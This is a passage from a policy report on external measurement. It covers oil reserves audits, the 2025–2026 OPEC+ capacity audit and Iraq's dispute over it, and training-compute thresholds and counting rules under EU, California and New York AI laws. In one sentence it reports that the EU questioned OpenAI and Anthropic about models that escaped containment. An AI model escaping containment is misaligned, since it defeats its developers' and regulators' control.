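The SEC asked whether it should require every company to hire an outsider to prepare or audit its reserve estimates. Most respondents opposed this. The opposing letters that the SEC cites include one from Shell and one from a W. van de Vijver, presumably Shell's former head of exploration and production.

Opponents of mandatory outside checks argued that a company's own staff know its fields best, particularly at large companies, and that there were too few qualified outside engineers. The first point is true, but Shell's staff also knew its fields best, and Shell still misreported its reserves. The shortage of engineers was a practical problem. It must have been manageable in Canada, which had required outside checks for five years by then, but the world's largest oil companies would each have needed many more engineers than a typical Canadian company.

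A company has to describe the internal controls that keep its reserve estimates objective and give the qualifications of the person in charge of the estimates. The SEC had drafted a list of qualifications and safeguards, but dropped it because licensing differs so much between countries. Shell would have found it awkward to disclose to investors that it had a single part-time auditor. But the rule requires only a "general discussion", and a company can easily write one that makes weak controls sound adequate.

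When a company files an outside auditor's report, the report must state what share of the reserves it covers, which data and methods the auditor used, and what the auditor concluded. This stops companies from relying on an auditor's reputation without showing what the auditor did.

A company also has to file the audit report only if it mentions the audit, so it can keep quiet about a result it dislikes. The audits that investors see may therefore be the favourable ones. In Canada, a company can't withhold an unfavourable report so easily, because it has to file a report every year.

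### What a reserves audit does

In a full evaluation, outside engineers use the company's data to make their own estimate of the reserves. DeGolyer and MacNaughton did this for Saudi Aramco's largest reservoirs. In an audit, the company's engineers make the estimate and the auditor reviews it. The Canadian rules accept either. *Form 51-101F2 Report on Reserves Data by Independent Qualified Evaluator*, an early version of the standard report, requires the signatory to state which was done.

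An audit starts with the company's own estimates and its files, including maps, well measurements, production histories and costs. The auditor then decides which properties to examine, usually beginning with the most valuable. The SEC considered limiting the word "audit" to checks that covered at least 80 per cent of the reserves in question, but decided that disclosing the percentage was enough. Some companies have a different part of their reserves audited each year, and a fixed minimum would have ruled that out.

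For the properties examined, the auditor tests the company's assumptions and compares its estimates with independent ones. Under the Society of Petroleum Engineers' standards, the auditor can normally call the company's total reasonable if the two totals differ by no more than 10 per cent. An invented example, in millions of barrels, shows what this allows:

| Field | Company's estimate | Auditor's estimate | Difference |
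|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | +25% |
| B | 30 | 34 | −12% |
| C | 20 | 21 | −5% |
| Total | 100 | 95 | +5% |

The auditor can approve the total even though the company's figure for Field A is a quarter too high. This is sensible if the errors are honest, because competent engineers often disagree about a single field and their differences tend to cancel out across fields. But it also lets a company keep one bad booking. An auditor who applied the SEC's rules properly would have rejected Shell's total for 2002, which was 30 per cent above the corrected figure, but the overstatement at Gorgon alone would have fitted easily within the tolerance.

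The 10 per cent audit tolerance is far too wide for checking the reserves replacement ratio. Shell reported reserves of about 20 billion barrels at the end of 1999 and produced 1.33 billion that year, so 10 per cent of its reserves was about 2 billion barrels, or one and a half years of production. If Shell had overstated its reserves by that much in a single year, the year's ratio would have risen by about 150 percentage points, and the total could still have passed an audit. An auditor has to check each year's additions separately to verify the ratio.

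The audit ends with an opinion on whether the methods, data, classification and quantities are reasonable. It does not guarantee that the oil will be recovered, and it may leave out matters that investors care about. One letter by Ryder Scott, an American reserves consultancy, covered 96 per cent of the proved oil and gas of a company called AMH at the end of 2018. Ryder Scott noted that these reserves accounted for 95 per cent of the discounted future income from AMH's Oklahoma properties, but that the income was AMH's own projection, which the consultants had not reviewed. A hasty reader could conclude that they had confirmed the income as well as the quantities. Miller Energy's investors would have most needed a check of the value.

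Companies can also pay less for a process review, in which an outsider examines their controls but gives no opinion on the quantities. The SEC lets them publicise such a review if they file the report. One commenter on the draft feared that this would give investors a false sense of security. Shell's experience with KPMG supports that fear.

### Did the reforms make reported reserves more accurate?

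Marc Badia, Miguel Duro, Bjorn Jorgensen and Gaizka Ormazábal compared Canadian and American oil companies from 2002 to 2011. *Striking oil with more precision in financial regulation*, published in IESE Insight by the business school where three of them teach, summarises the results. Canadian companies revised their proved reserves sharply downwards in 2003, the year of the Canadian reform, and American companies did not. American companies made even steeper downward revisions in 2008, when there was nothing similar in Canada.

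Comparing Canadian and American companies helps to explain the 2003 reserve cuts in Canada. Companies were preparing their 2003 year-end figures when the Shell scandal broke in January 2004. If the scandal had frightened Canadian companies into cutting their reserves, it should have frightened American ones too. A fall in the oil price would also have affected both countries. The new Canadian rules are therefore the most likely cause.

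The American result is much less convincing. The SEC's *Oil and Gas Reporting Modernization* (2024), a guide for small companies, says that companies could not adopt the new rules early. The rules first applied to financial years ending on or after 31 December 2009, so companies calculated their reserves for the end of 2008 under the old rules, using the price on a single day. The price of oil had fallen by more than half during 2008, and that alone could have removed many barrels from proved reserves.

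Companies blamed prices for their revisions. According to IESE Insight, the researchers doubted this explanation because Canadian companies showed no similar fall. But Canadian companies used forecast prices, which need not drop as far as the price on a single day in December. Some American companies may also have corrected their reserve estimates before the rules changed, since the SEC had published its proposals in June 2008. The two causes are hard to separate in that year's data.

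The researchers credit the new requirement that proved reserves have at least a 90 per cent chance of recovery. This explanation is also doubtful in the American case. The SEC wrote that its new wording was not meant to change the level of certainty required, and it loosened the tests for technology and undrilled sites at the same time.

The study also found that changes in reserves were more informative to the stock market after the reforms, and that a price spread that indicates how unequally informed investors are had narrowed. Investors apparently trusted the figures more, but only later production can show whether the figures were more accurate.

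None of this isolates the effect of compulsory audits. Canada introduced its outside check together with a stricter definition of proved reserves, and either could explain the cuts of 2003. Comparing audited with unaudited American companies would not isolate the effect either, because any difference in accuracy might come from company size. The SEC understood that the vast majority of small companies already hired outsiders to prepare or certify their estimates, while large ones tended to rely on their own staff. The case for compulsory audits therefore rests more on what went wrong at Shell and El Paso than on statistics.

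Canadian regulators continued to find problems in reserve reporting after the reform. In December 2011 they issued new guidance, and Mondaq's *Revised CSA Staff Notice 51-327*, a legal commentary, took it as a sign of growing concern about whether companies and their advisers were following the "spirit and intent" of the rules. The Alberta Securities Commission's *2016 Oil and Gas Review* (2016) lists potentially misleading statements about drilling sites, and estimates that did not make clear whether a qualified person had prepared them. Some companies had also published the wrong opening or closing balance for their reserves. Checking this requires no knowledge of geology, because one year's opening balance should match the previous year's closing balance. The list does not show how common these faults were, but it does show that regulators still have to read filings that an outsider has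 signed.

The American definition also provides a test that anyone can apply. Reasonable certainty now means that, as engineers learn more, their estimate of a field's total yield is "much more likely to increase or remain constant than to decrease". A company whose engineers repeatedly lower their estimates for reasons other than price is probably not meeting that standard, even if its auditor says it is.

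Shale companies have a poor record on a similar measure, though not one that directly concerns proved reserves. Ryder Scott's *2020 Newsletters* (2020) describe a Wall Street Journal analysis of some 16,000 wells owned by 29 of the biggest producers in Texas and North Dakota. Two thirds of the companies' projections from 2014 to 2017 appeared too optimistic. About half should have been too high if the projections had been unbiased middle estimates. The excess could be an honest mistake, because neighbouring wells share geology and engineers may apply one wrong assumption to thousands of them.

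The newsletter also reports that when oil prices fell, producers began to emphasize "estimated ultimate recoveries", the total that their wells might eventually yield, over reserves. Unlike reserves, these totals can include oil that isn't profitable to extract under current conditions. A company can therefore follow every rule on proved reserves and still mislead investors with a different number. AI developers could similarly report the results of a regulated test accurately while advertising those of a more flattering one.

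## The OPEC+ audit of production capacity, 2025–2026

On 30 November 2025, OPEC+ (OPEC and a group of allied producers led by Russia) agreed to let outside consultants assess how much oil most of its members could produce. It planned to base its 2027 quotas on the results. A year later Iraq rejected its result as too low, and the group postponed the decision on quotas. An international agreement on AI could run into the same problem if it needs rival states to accept an outsider's measurement of something they would rather report themselves.

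### Checking the oil that members pump

OPEC has long struggled to establish even how much oil its members produce. In the mid-1980s it hired outside accountants to check their output. It now compares members' own production reports with estimates from outside parties, known as secondary sources, which include trade publications such as Platts and Argus. The practice goes back to old disputes over members' reported production, according to *OPEC+ Members to Undergo Annual Oil Capacity Audit Under New Plan*, a Reuters report by Lawler, Ghaddar and Astakhova.

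Secondary sources can track a country's oil production without its permission, because the oil travels through pipelines, ports and refineries, where outsiders can count or estimate much of it. They can't track capacity this way, because unused capacity leaves no trace outside the country's oil fields.

OPEC+ wanted to know how much its members could produce because its quotas no longer matched their capacity. It sets each quota by subtracting any agreed cut from a baseline level of output. If a country has a baseline of 1 million barrels a day but can pump only 800,000, a 10 per cent cut gives it a quota of 900,000. It complies without reducing its output, and countries with spare capacity have to make the actual cuts. In October 2025, 12 of the 18 members with quotas pumped less than their targets, according to Platts data that Lawler and colleagues cite.

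DeGolyer and MacNaughton, the Dallas consultancy that had audited Saudi Arabia's largest reservoirs, was to carry out most of the audit. An article on its website, *OPEC+ keeps output increase on hold, approves new quota system* (2025), describes the old baselines as a patchwork that critics had long considered out of line with real capacity. Gulf producers had invested heavily in new capacity, while the capacity of some African producers had declined. Accurate baselines would therefore shift quotas from those African producers to the Gulf, and governments find it politically hard to accept a lower figure. Angola left OPEC in 2024 after an earlier attempt to assess capacities gave it a lower target than it had asked for.

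### What counts as capacity

OPEC defines maximum sustainable capacity as the average output of crude oil that a country can reach within 90 days and hold for a full year, including planned maintenance, according to Argus' *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025). Suppose a country can pump 5 million barrels a day for eleven months but only 3.8 million in the month when it shuts some fields for maintenance. Its maximum sustainable capacity is 4.9 million, even if it could reach 5.3 million for a week or two.

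The definition also leaves room for judgement about the future. Output from existing wells declines, so a country usually has to drill new ones to hold its output steady for a year. If wells that produce 5 million barrels a day lose 6 per cent of their output evenly over the year, they average only 4.85 million, and the country can claim the full 5 million only if new wells make up the difference. According to Argus, the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said the assessments would consider planned drilling and new projects. The consultants therefore have to decide which plans are credible, much as engineers do when a company books reserves at undrilled sites.

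Capacity is still a much better basis for quotas than reserves, because a country can prove at least part of its claim by pumping the oil. The month-long test that Sandrea proposed would catch gross exaggeration, though a country might sustain a rate of production for a month that it couldn't sustain for a year.

OPEC+ had earlier planned for three external sources to assess production capacity by November 2026, according to S&P Global (2025). In May 2025 the members asked OPEC's secretariat to develop a mechanism for assessing capacity, and that November they approved one that would run from January to September 2026 and then repeat every year from March. MEES (2025) called the agreement historic and expected it to help the group manage the market.

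Annual updates should keep capacity figures from going unchanged for years, as the Gulf's reported reserves did. They also make each assessment matter less, because a country that thinks its figure is too low can seek a higher one a year later. But they give every member a chance to bargain each year.

### Three methods for 22 countries

DeGolyer and MacNaughton was to assess 19 of the 22 members. The other three, Russia, Iran and Venezuela, were under American sanctions and objected to being assessed by an American firm. The sanctions may also have made the work difficult for the firm. Lawler and colleagues reported that OPEC+ expected to appoint an Indian firm for Russia and Venezuela. One of their sources said the group needed this flexibility to reach an agreement.

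The exceptions make the results harder to compare. When a group divides a limited total, a generous assessment of one member leaves less for the others. Russia's quota was almost 10 million barrels a day in late 2026. If its true capacity were about equal to that and its assessors overstated it by 5 per cent, its baseline would be almost 500,000 barrels a day too high. That is more than the difference between Iraq's claim and the consultants' figure.

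Iran chose not to have an engineering assessment. Its capacity for 2027 was to equal its average production in August, September and October 2026. The article on DeGolyer and MacNaughton's website mentions "domestic figures" for Iran, but Argus reported that OPEC would use estimates from secondary sources, including Argus itself. Those estimates would be harder for Iran to manipulate. However, this method measures what Iran produced, which may be much less than it could produce.

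DeGolyer and MacNaughton, which had previously worked for Saudi Aramco, was now measuring the capacity of Saudi Arabia and of countries competing with it for quotas. Nothing in the press reports suggests that the firm favoured its former client, and few firms with the skills for such work have never worked for any of these producers. Still, a country that dislikes its result could cite this connection to question it.

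### Iraq's objection

In June 2026, ministers said it was important to complete the assessment for every member, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *41st OPEC and non-OPEC Ministerial Meeting*. In mid-November, OPEC's secretary general, Haitham Al Ghais, said that an "independent and objective process" had established the members' capacities for the first time. Later that month, news outlets reported that Iraq had rejected its result.

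Press reports disagree about what that result was. Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026), in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*, give a preliminary figure of 4.9 million barrels a day, which they heard from people with knowledge of the matter. Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* cites a Bloomberg report that put it at 5 million. Iraq's oil minister wrote to OPEC that the country could reach 5.2 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Iraq rejects OPEC review that puts oil production capacity below 5 million* (2026). Mohsen al-Mandalawi, the deputy prime minister for energy, then said that Iraq was negotiating for a quota of 5.9 million. Together with Iraq's output in October 2026, these figures give five different levels:

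| Figure for Iraq | Million barrels a day | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Output in October, outside estimate | 4.49 | OPEC's secondary sources |
| Output in October, as reported | Nearly 4.9 | Iraq |
| Assessed capacity | 4.9 or 5.0 | Consultants, according to press reports |
| Claimed capacity | 5.2 | Iraq's oil minister |
| Quota sought | 5.9 | Iraq's deputy prime minister |

Iraq's claim is 4 to 6 per cent above the consultants' figure, which would be within the 10 per cent tolerance for reserves audits. That tolerance doesn't apply to production capacity, but it suggests that competent engineers could disagree by this much in good faith.

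But an extra 300,000 barrels a day would bring in about $27 million a day, or $10 billion a year, at the Brent crude price of $90.84 a barrel just before the November meeting. This is an upper estimate, because it assumes that Iraq's quota would rise by the full amount, that the country could export all the extra oil and that the price would not fall. Still, it explains why a government would fight over a gap that an auditor of reserves might accept.

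Iraq's figure for its October output differed from the secondary sources' estimate by about 400,000 barrels a day, a wider gap than the one between the two capacity figures. This is odd, because oil already produced should be easier to measure than capacity. To reach 5.2 million barrels a day within 90 days, Iraq would have to raise output by 16 per cent from the secondary sources' estimate, but by only about 6 per cent from its own figure. An auditor who accepted Iraq's production data would therefore find its capacity claim much more believable.

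Iraq's incentives may have changed too. A country that pumps more than its quota normally wants to understate its output, but it wants to overstate it while consultants are assessing its capacity. Iraq's figure for October was higher than the outsiders' estimate, which is consistent with overstatement but doesn't prove misreporting. Outsiders may have missed oil that Iraq used at home or moved by unusual routes during the war, or the two figures may have covered slightly different oil.

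The request for 5.9 million is harder to defend as a measurement, because it exceeds even the capacity the oil minister claimed. It might be an opening bid, or it might reflect expansion that Iraq has planned but not completed. According to a Reuters report in Gulf Times, *Iraq seen to consider suspending Opec membership amid capacity clash* (2026), a senior Iraqi energy official said the country needed higher production to support its economy and was no longer willing to hold back its expansion. That is a serious argument for a larger quota, but it isn't evidence of how much oil Iraq can pump. Johnston (2026), in *OPEC Takes An Indefinite Breather*, accuses Iraq of demanding an unreasonably high capacity estimate, a criticism that fits 5.9 million much better than 5.2 million.

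Kazakhstan also considered its result too low, according to Astakhova and colleagues, who don't give the figure. In October 2025 it had exceeded its quota by 144,000 barrels a day, more than any other member, so it could produce more than its quota, but not necessarily more than the consultants concluded. An awkward feature of capacity-based quotas is that a country can produce evidence for a higher quota by breaking its current one, while a country that complies has to persuade the consultants that its idle wells would work.

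### The meeting of 29 November 2026

According to the OPEC statement quoted in Sputnik's *Several OPEC+ States to Hold Extra Consultations to Assess Output Capacity* (2026), the members met online and endorsed the results "as a reference" for the 2027 baselines. OPEC also noted in the statement that some members had asked for further talks with the consultants, to finish by the end of March 2027. OPEC+ will decide on output at its next full meeting on 6 June 2027, or earlier if market conditions allow.

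The endorsement did not turn the results into quotas, and the new statement listed none for 2027. The previous agreement had fixed overall output only until 31 December 2026, according to Rigzone's *OPEC+ Reaffirms Decision to Pause Production Hikes*. Johnston noticed that OPEC+ had not explicitly extended the old targets, but delegates told Reuters these would stay in place for the first quarter. OPEC+ blamed "current market conditions and uncertainty" for the postponement, according to AFP's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026), but delegates said Iraq had challenged the findings and the talks had been difficult.

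The delay also disrupts the annual timetable. Members were to prepare data for the 2028 assessment in January and February 2027, and that assessment was to start in March, so Iraq could still be disputing its first result when the consultants start on the next one. Baselines that OPEC+ adopts in June would apply to only about half of 2027, unless it changes the period they cover.

The day after the meeting, Reuters reported that Iraq was considering suspending its OPEC membership or leaving. Its three sources included the senior energy official, who said Iraqi officials had discussed a suspension before the meeting. They had then asked Saudi Arabia by phone to support a higher quota, and the Saudis had refused. Reuters had also reported that the United States was pressing Iraq and Venezuela to leave.

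Iraq's oil ministry quickly denied that Iraq intended to leave OPEC or that any country had pressured it. It called its position on capacity "purely technical", according to Ya Libnan's *Iraq denies intention to suspend OPEC membership, Reuters* (2026). Lee's *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment* (2026) reported on 2 December that the ministry considered different views normal in such assessments. The denial and the original report may both be accurate, since officials can discuss a suspension that the government never adopts. Ya Libnan also describes disagreement about OPEC membership within Iraq's political and energy establishment.

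### Measuring capacity during a war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, two months after the assessments were due to begin. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf, and attacked oil facilities in neighbouring countries. By November, many OPEC+ members were producing far less than their capacity would normally allow, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

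Current output is therefore a poor guide to what these countries could produce in peacetime, and older records are inconclusive. When OPEC+ approved the audit, its members had been under production targets for more than five years, so few of them had recently shown how much they could produce at full rate. Sandrea's test would also be impractical for a country that can't ship the extra oil, because its storage tanks would fill up.

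Taken literally, the 90-day limit lets a country count a damaged plant that it can repair in 60 days but not one that needs 120, which gives governments a reason to promise fast repairs. The definition is less clear about shipping. Iraq's wells may be intact while tankers can't safely reach its ports. Since the definition concerns production, a blocked sea route arguably shouldn't reduce Iraq's capacity, but Iraq can't sustain its output for a full year if it has nowhere to send the oil.

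Jorge Leon, an analyst at Rystad Energy, observed that every country with a shortfall can credibly call it temporary. Russia has the largest shortfall. In October 2026 it produced 8.4 million barrels a day, about 1.5 million below its quota, while it and Ukraine were attacking each other's energy infrastructure. A year earlier, Platts had put the Russian shortfall at only 101,000 barrels a day. A large cut to Russia's baseline would be unfair if the lost output is coming back soon, but if it isn't, leaving the baseline alone would let Russia keep a quota it can't use, which is the problem the audit was supposed to solve.

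Iran's special rule now looks even worse than when the group agreed to it, because the three months that determine Iran's capacity fell in the middle of the war. If the fighting reduced production, the rule would treat the lost production as capacity Iran never had. A country that could pump 3 million barrels a day in peacetime but averaged 2 million during those months would get a baseline a third too low, however accurately the secondary sources counted its production.

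The consultants could reduce the confusion by giving two figures for each country, one for what it can produce and deliver now and one for what it could produce if its facilities were repaired and its export routes were open. Ministers would still have to choose between the figures, but they would be arguing openly about how to treat war damage instead of presenting that argument as a dispute over engineering.

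### When the audited country can leave

The UAE left OPEC+ in May 2026, before the assessments were due to finish, even though it seemed to be one of the countries with the most to gain from an audit. It had expanded its capacity and wanted a higher target, and the Saudi energy minister had promised that the process would reward countries that invested in production. But the UAE wanted to increase its production sharply. A larger baseline still comes with a quota, so even a perfectly accurate audit can't satisfy a member that objects to having one.

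A rough calculation shows what a country weighs when it considers leaving. Inside the group it sells its quota at the price that the group's cuts support. Outside, it can sell everything it is able to pump, but its exit may lower the price. Ignoring costs and politics, it earns more by staying if

fall in price > 1 − (quota ÷ capacity)

where the fall is a share of the current price. Suppose Iraq can really pump 5.2 million barrels a day, and OPEC+ sets every quota at 90 per cent of the baseline. With a baseline of 5.2 million, Iraq's quota is 4.68 million, and leaving pays unless the price drops by more than 10 per cent. With a baseline of 4.9 million, the quota is 4.41 million, and the price would have to drop by more than 15 per cent to make leaving a mistake. At $90 a barrel, that means a fall to about $76. The lower assessment makes it more attractive to leave, whether or not it is correct.

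The war weakens Iraq's threat to leave OPEC for now, because Iraq can't profit from freedom to export while its main route is blocked. The threat would become more serious once shipping recovers. Other members would also suffer if Iraq left, because it is OPEC's second-largest producer and the group's cuts would have less effect on the price without it. They therefore have a reason to give Iraq a higher capacity figure than the evidence supports.

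Smaller producers can't bargain in the same way. Malaysia said in June that it wanted any new baselines to be "fair, realistic" and in line with members' production outlook, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia committed to 2026 energy production targets, global supply stability* (2026). The group could lose Malaysia with much less effect on the oil price. If members' bargaining power influences the final figures, the audit may be strict with small producers and lenient with large ones.

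Companies can't escape the SEC's rules as easily as countries can leave OPEC+. Even Pemex, a state company, followed the rules to keep its access to American lenders. OPEC+ mainly offers its members a higher oil price, and a country that leaves still benefits from that price as long as the others keep cutting production. An agreement on AI could keep its members if it gave them something valuable that they couldn't get elsewhere, such as access to advanced chips.

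Even so, the audit has narrowed the dispute. Iraq had to argue with consultants in 2026 over a difference of about 6 per cent in its capacity, whereas in 1987 it could raise its reported reserves by 39 per cent without explaining why. Most members have not publicly challenged their own audit results. The talks in early 2027 may correct a mistake in Iraq's figure. If the figure goes up, the consultants should publish what changed, such as new well tests, a finished project or a different assumption about repairs. Otherwise, outsiders will have good reason to suspect that OPEC+ raised it to keep Iraq from leaving.

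## Reporting training compute to regulators

Iraq and the consultants were arguing partly about the future, since capacity depends on wells that nobody has drilled yet. Training compute is more like past output, so disputes about it should be easier to settle. But developers often have to estimate it before training starts, and they have some freedom to choose which operations to count. The European Union, California and New York use the figure to decide which developers have legal duties.

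### Who has to report

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| Compute threshold (operations) | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Duties apply from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |

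The EU has the lowest threshold and the only clear duty to report the compute figure itself. A developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model passes 10^25 FLOP, or once the developer learns that it will. Because companies reserve chips long before a large training run, the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) expect them to estimate the total beforehand and to notify the Commission then if the estimate is above the threshold. They have to give the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how they reached it. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking the total, including any training after the model's release.

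The law treats a model above the threshold as posing "systemic risk", so its developer has to test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer may argue that the model lags behind the best ones, but has to comply while the Commission considers the argument.

The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is now 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks after fines became possible, the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).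 But it prefers to settle problems in talks with companies and keep its formal powers in reserve, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a state law in AGORA's database of AI laws, uses compute to decide which developers it covers but doesn't make them publish the figure. Developers above the compute threshold have to publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. Those with revenue above $500 million also have to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. A developer that wrongly placed its model below the threshold would publish none of this, and outsiders would have no compute figure to dispute.

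Only large developers face California's penalty, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a large developer. An EU fine of 3 per cent would cost a company with that revenue 15 times as much, and the gap grows with revenue. A company that ignored several duties could face several penalties in California, but it would take many to deter a company that earns billions.

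New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026. An earlier version covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version follows California's definition instead. It also caps penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department may therefore be able to specify how developers should count compute, which California's law mostly leaves open.

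US President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The requirement lapsed in January 2025.

### Counting from the chips

A developer can calculate training compute from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

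Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the share of that peak that chips achieve in practice, when they have to wait for data and for one another.

Suppose a developer uses 3,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. At full speed they would perform 2.33 × 10^25 operations. The total therefore depends on utilisation:

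| Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 45% | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 50% | 1.17 × 10^25 | Yes |

The model crosses the threshold at about 43 per cent utilisation. Before training, the developer can only predict utilisation from earlier runs, and an honest engineer could easily choose 40 or 45 per cent. The Commission assumed 50 per cent when it estimated the compute used to train two small models from their published chip-hours.

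### Counting from the model

The second method ignores the chips and starts from the size of the model and its training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model processes. The 6 is there because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to produce the model's prediction (the forward pass) and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

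Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9.0 × 10^24 operations. With 17 trillion tokens, it would take 1.02 × 10^25 and cross the EU threshold. A small model can also take more compute to train than a larger one. The European Commission calculates 7.5 × 10^22 operations for a model with 3.8 billion parameters but 1.3 × 10^23 for one with 600 million, because the smaller model was trained on eleven times as many tokens.

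This formula works for models that use all their parameters for every token, but many large models use only some of them. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for any one token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. An outsider who knew only the total number of parameters would get 5.4 × 10^25, which is 15 times too high and would wrongly place the model above the threshold.

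An examiner with the data for both methods can check one against the other. If the 100-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens with the 3,000 chips in 90 days, utilisation must have been about 39 per cent (9.0 × 10^24 ÷ 2.33 × 10^25). A developer who claimed 25 per cent would have to explain the difference.

The two counts can also differ legitimately because developers sometimes make the chips repeat part of the calculation to save memory. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work by a third, from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The Commission lets developers leave out these repeats, so the chips might perform 1.2 × 10^25 operations while the developer correctly reports 9.0 × 10^24.

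### Which operations belong to the model

The formulas leave open which compute to count. The Commission says developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but its guidelines exempt several activities. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting nearly everything a developer spends on the project.

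| Activity | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Generating private training data with AI | Count, including discarded samples | Count |
| Generating training data that is public | Leave out | Leave out if others released it freely |
| Failed experiments | Leave out if only staff learn from them | Count |
| Training the "teacher" for distillation | Leave out | Count |
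| Training models that are later merged | Count | Count, unless others released them freely |
| Safety tests that don't improve the model | Leave out | Leave out |

**Synthetic data** is training material that an AI model has generated. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission wants it to count the compute used to generate all 100. A 400-billion-parameter model that writes 10 trillion tokens uses about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10^24 operations, which is most of the way to the EU threshold. But if the developer makes the data public, none of this compute counts, because the Commission thinks such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. Few companies would give competitors a valuable dataset just to lower their count, but one that planned to publish it anyway would benefit. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators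 could still count resources that the same developer released within, say, the previous six months.

**Failed runs.** If a developer trains five versions of a model and keeps the best, Casper and colleagues would count the compute for all five. The Commission's guidelines don't settle whether the four rejected versions count. They exempt research that helps only through the lessons people draw from it, which might cover those versions. But they count rejected data samples because the developer needed them to find the good ones, and the same could be true of rejected models.

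Distillation means training a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" model. Suppose training the teacher took 9 × 10^25 operations and training the student took 5 × 10^24. The student is below the EU threshold even though it may have much of the teacher's ability. The developer has to count the operations the teacher uses to write private training text, but not those used to train the teacher.

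The developer would normally have duties for the teacher model as well. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping the teacher in-house may not avoid them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules also cover models used internally for processes essential to a product or service for others. Training a student model for sale might qualify, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

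Casper and colleagues give an example of how a narrow count can mislead. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop, a figure that left out the cost of the teacher model behind some of V3's abilities. DeepSeek did state that the figure covered only V3's official training and not earlier research, but many readers took it for the cost of the whole project.

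After initial training, developers may train a model further through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, the model learns from a smaller, more specialised set of examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training favours the attempts that score well. California's law explicitly counts the compute used for both, and the EU also counts it when the original developer does the training.

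The EU is more lenient with companies that modify somebody else's model. Such a company takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the company could add almost 2 × 10^25 without taking on those duties, which is almost twice the amount that triggers a notification for a new model. If the company can't know or estimate the original compute, and the original poses systemic risk, the limit falls to a third of 10^25, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore make the rules stricter for customers who modify its model.

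**Merged models** combine the parameters of several models, for example by averaging them. The Commission adds up the compute used to train all of them, so merging three separately trained models of 4 × 10^24 FLOP each produces a model above the threshold. Without this rule, a developer could split a large project into parts that were each too small to report.

Two developers who performed the same operations could report totals on opposite sides of a threshold if they counted those operations differently. Similarly, Pemex's reported proved reserves fell by 28 per cent when it changed its definition of "proved".

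### Proposals for stricter accounting

In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI companies, recommended counting only the complete training run behind the final model, excluding repeated calculations and abandoned branches. Casper and colleagues object that developers could then move work into exempt activities. They have a point, especially about distillation. But the narrow count is easier to apply, because companies often use the same research for several models and, under a broad count, would have to divide that compute among them. A broad count is also harder to predict before training starts, which is when the EU wants companies to report it.

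Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will stay unclear. They want developers to submit an itemised report that an auditor could check, with a justification for each estimate and exemption. This may be their most useful proposal, because it would work with either a broad or a narrow definition. A regulator who had the separate items could recalculate the total under another rule, which is impossible with a single number.

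They also want separate thresholds for compute and cost, either of which would trigger legal duties. A developer can lower one figure by raising the other, for example by replacing expensive human-written data, which takes hardly any compute, with cheap machine-written data, which takes a lot. New York's earlier version applied only to models that exceeded both thresholds, so a developer could have escaped it by keeping either figure low.

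### A margin of 30 per cent

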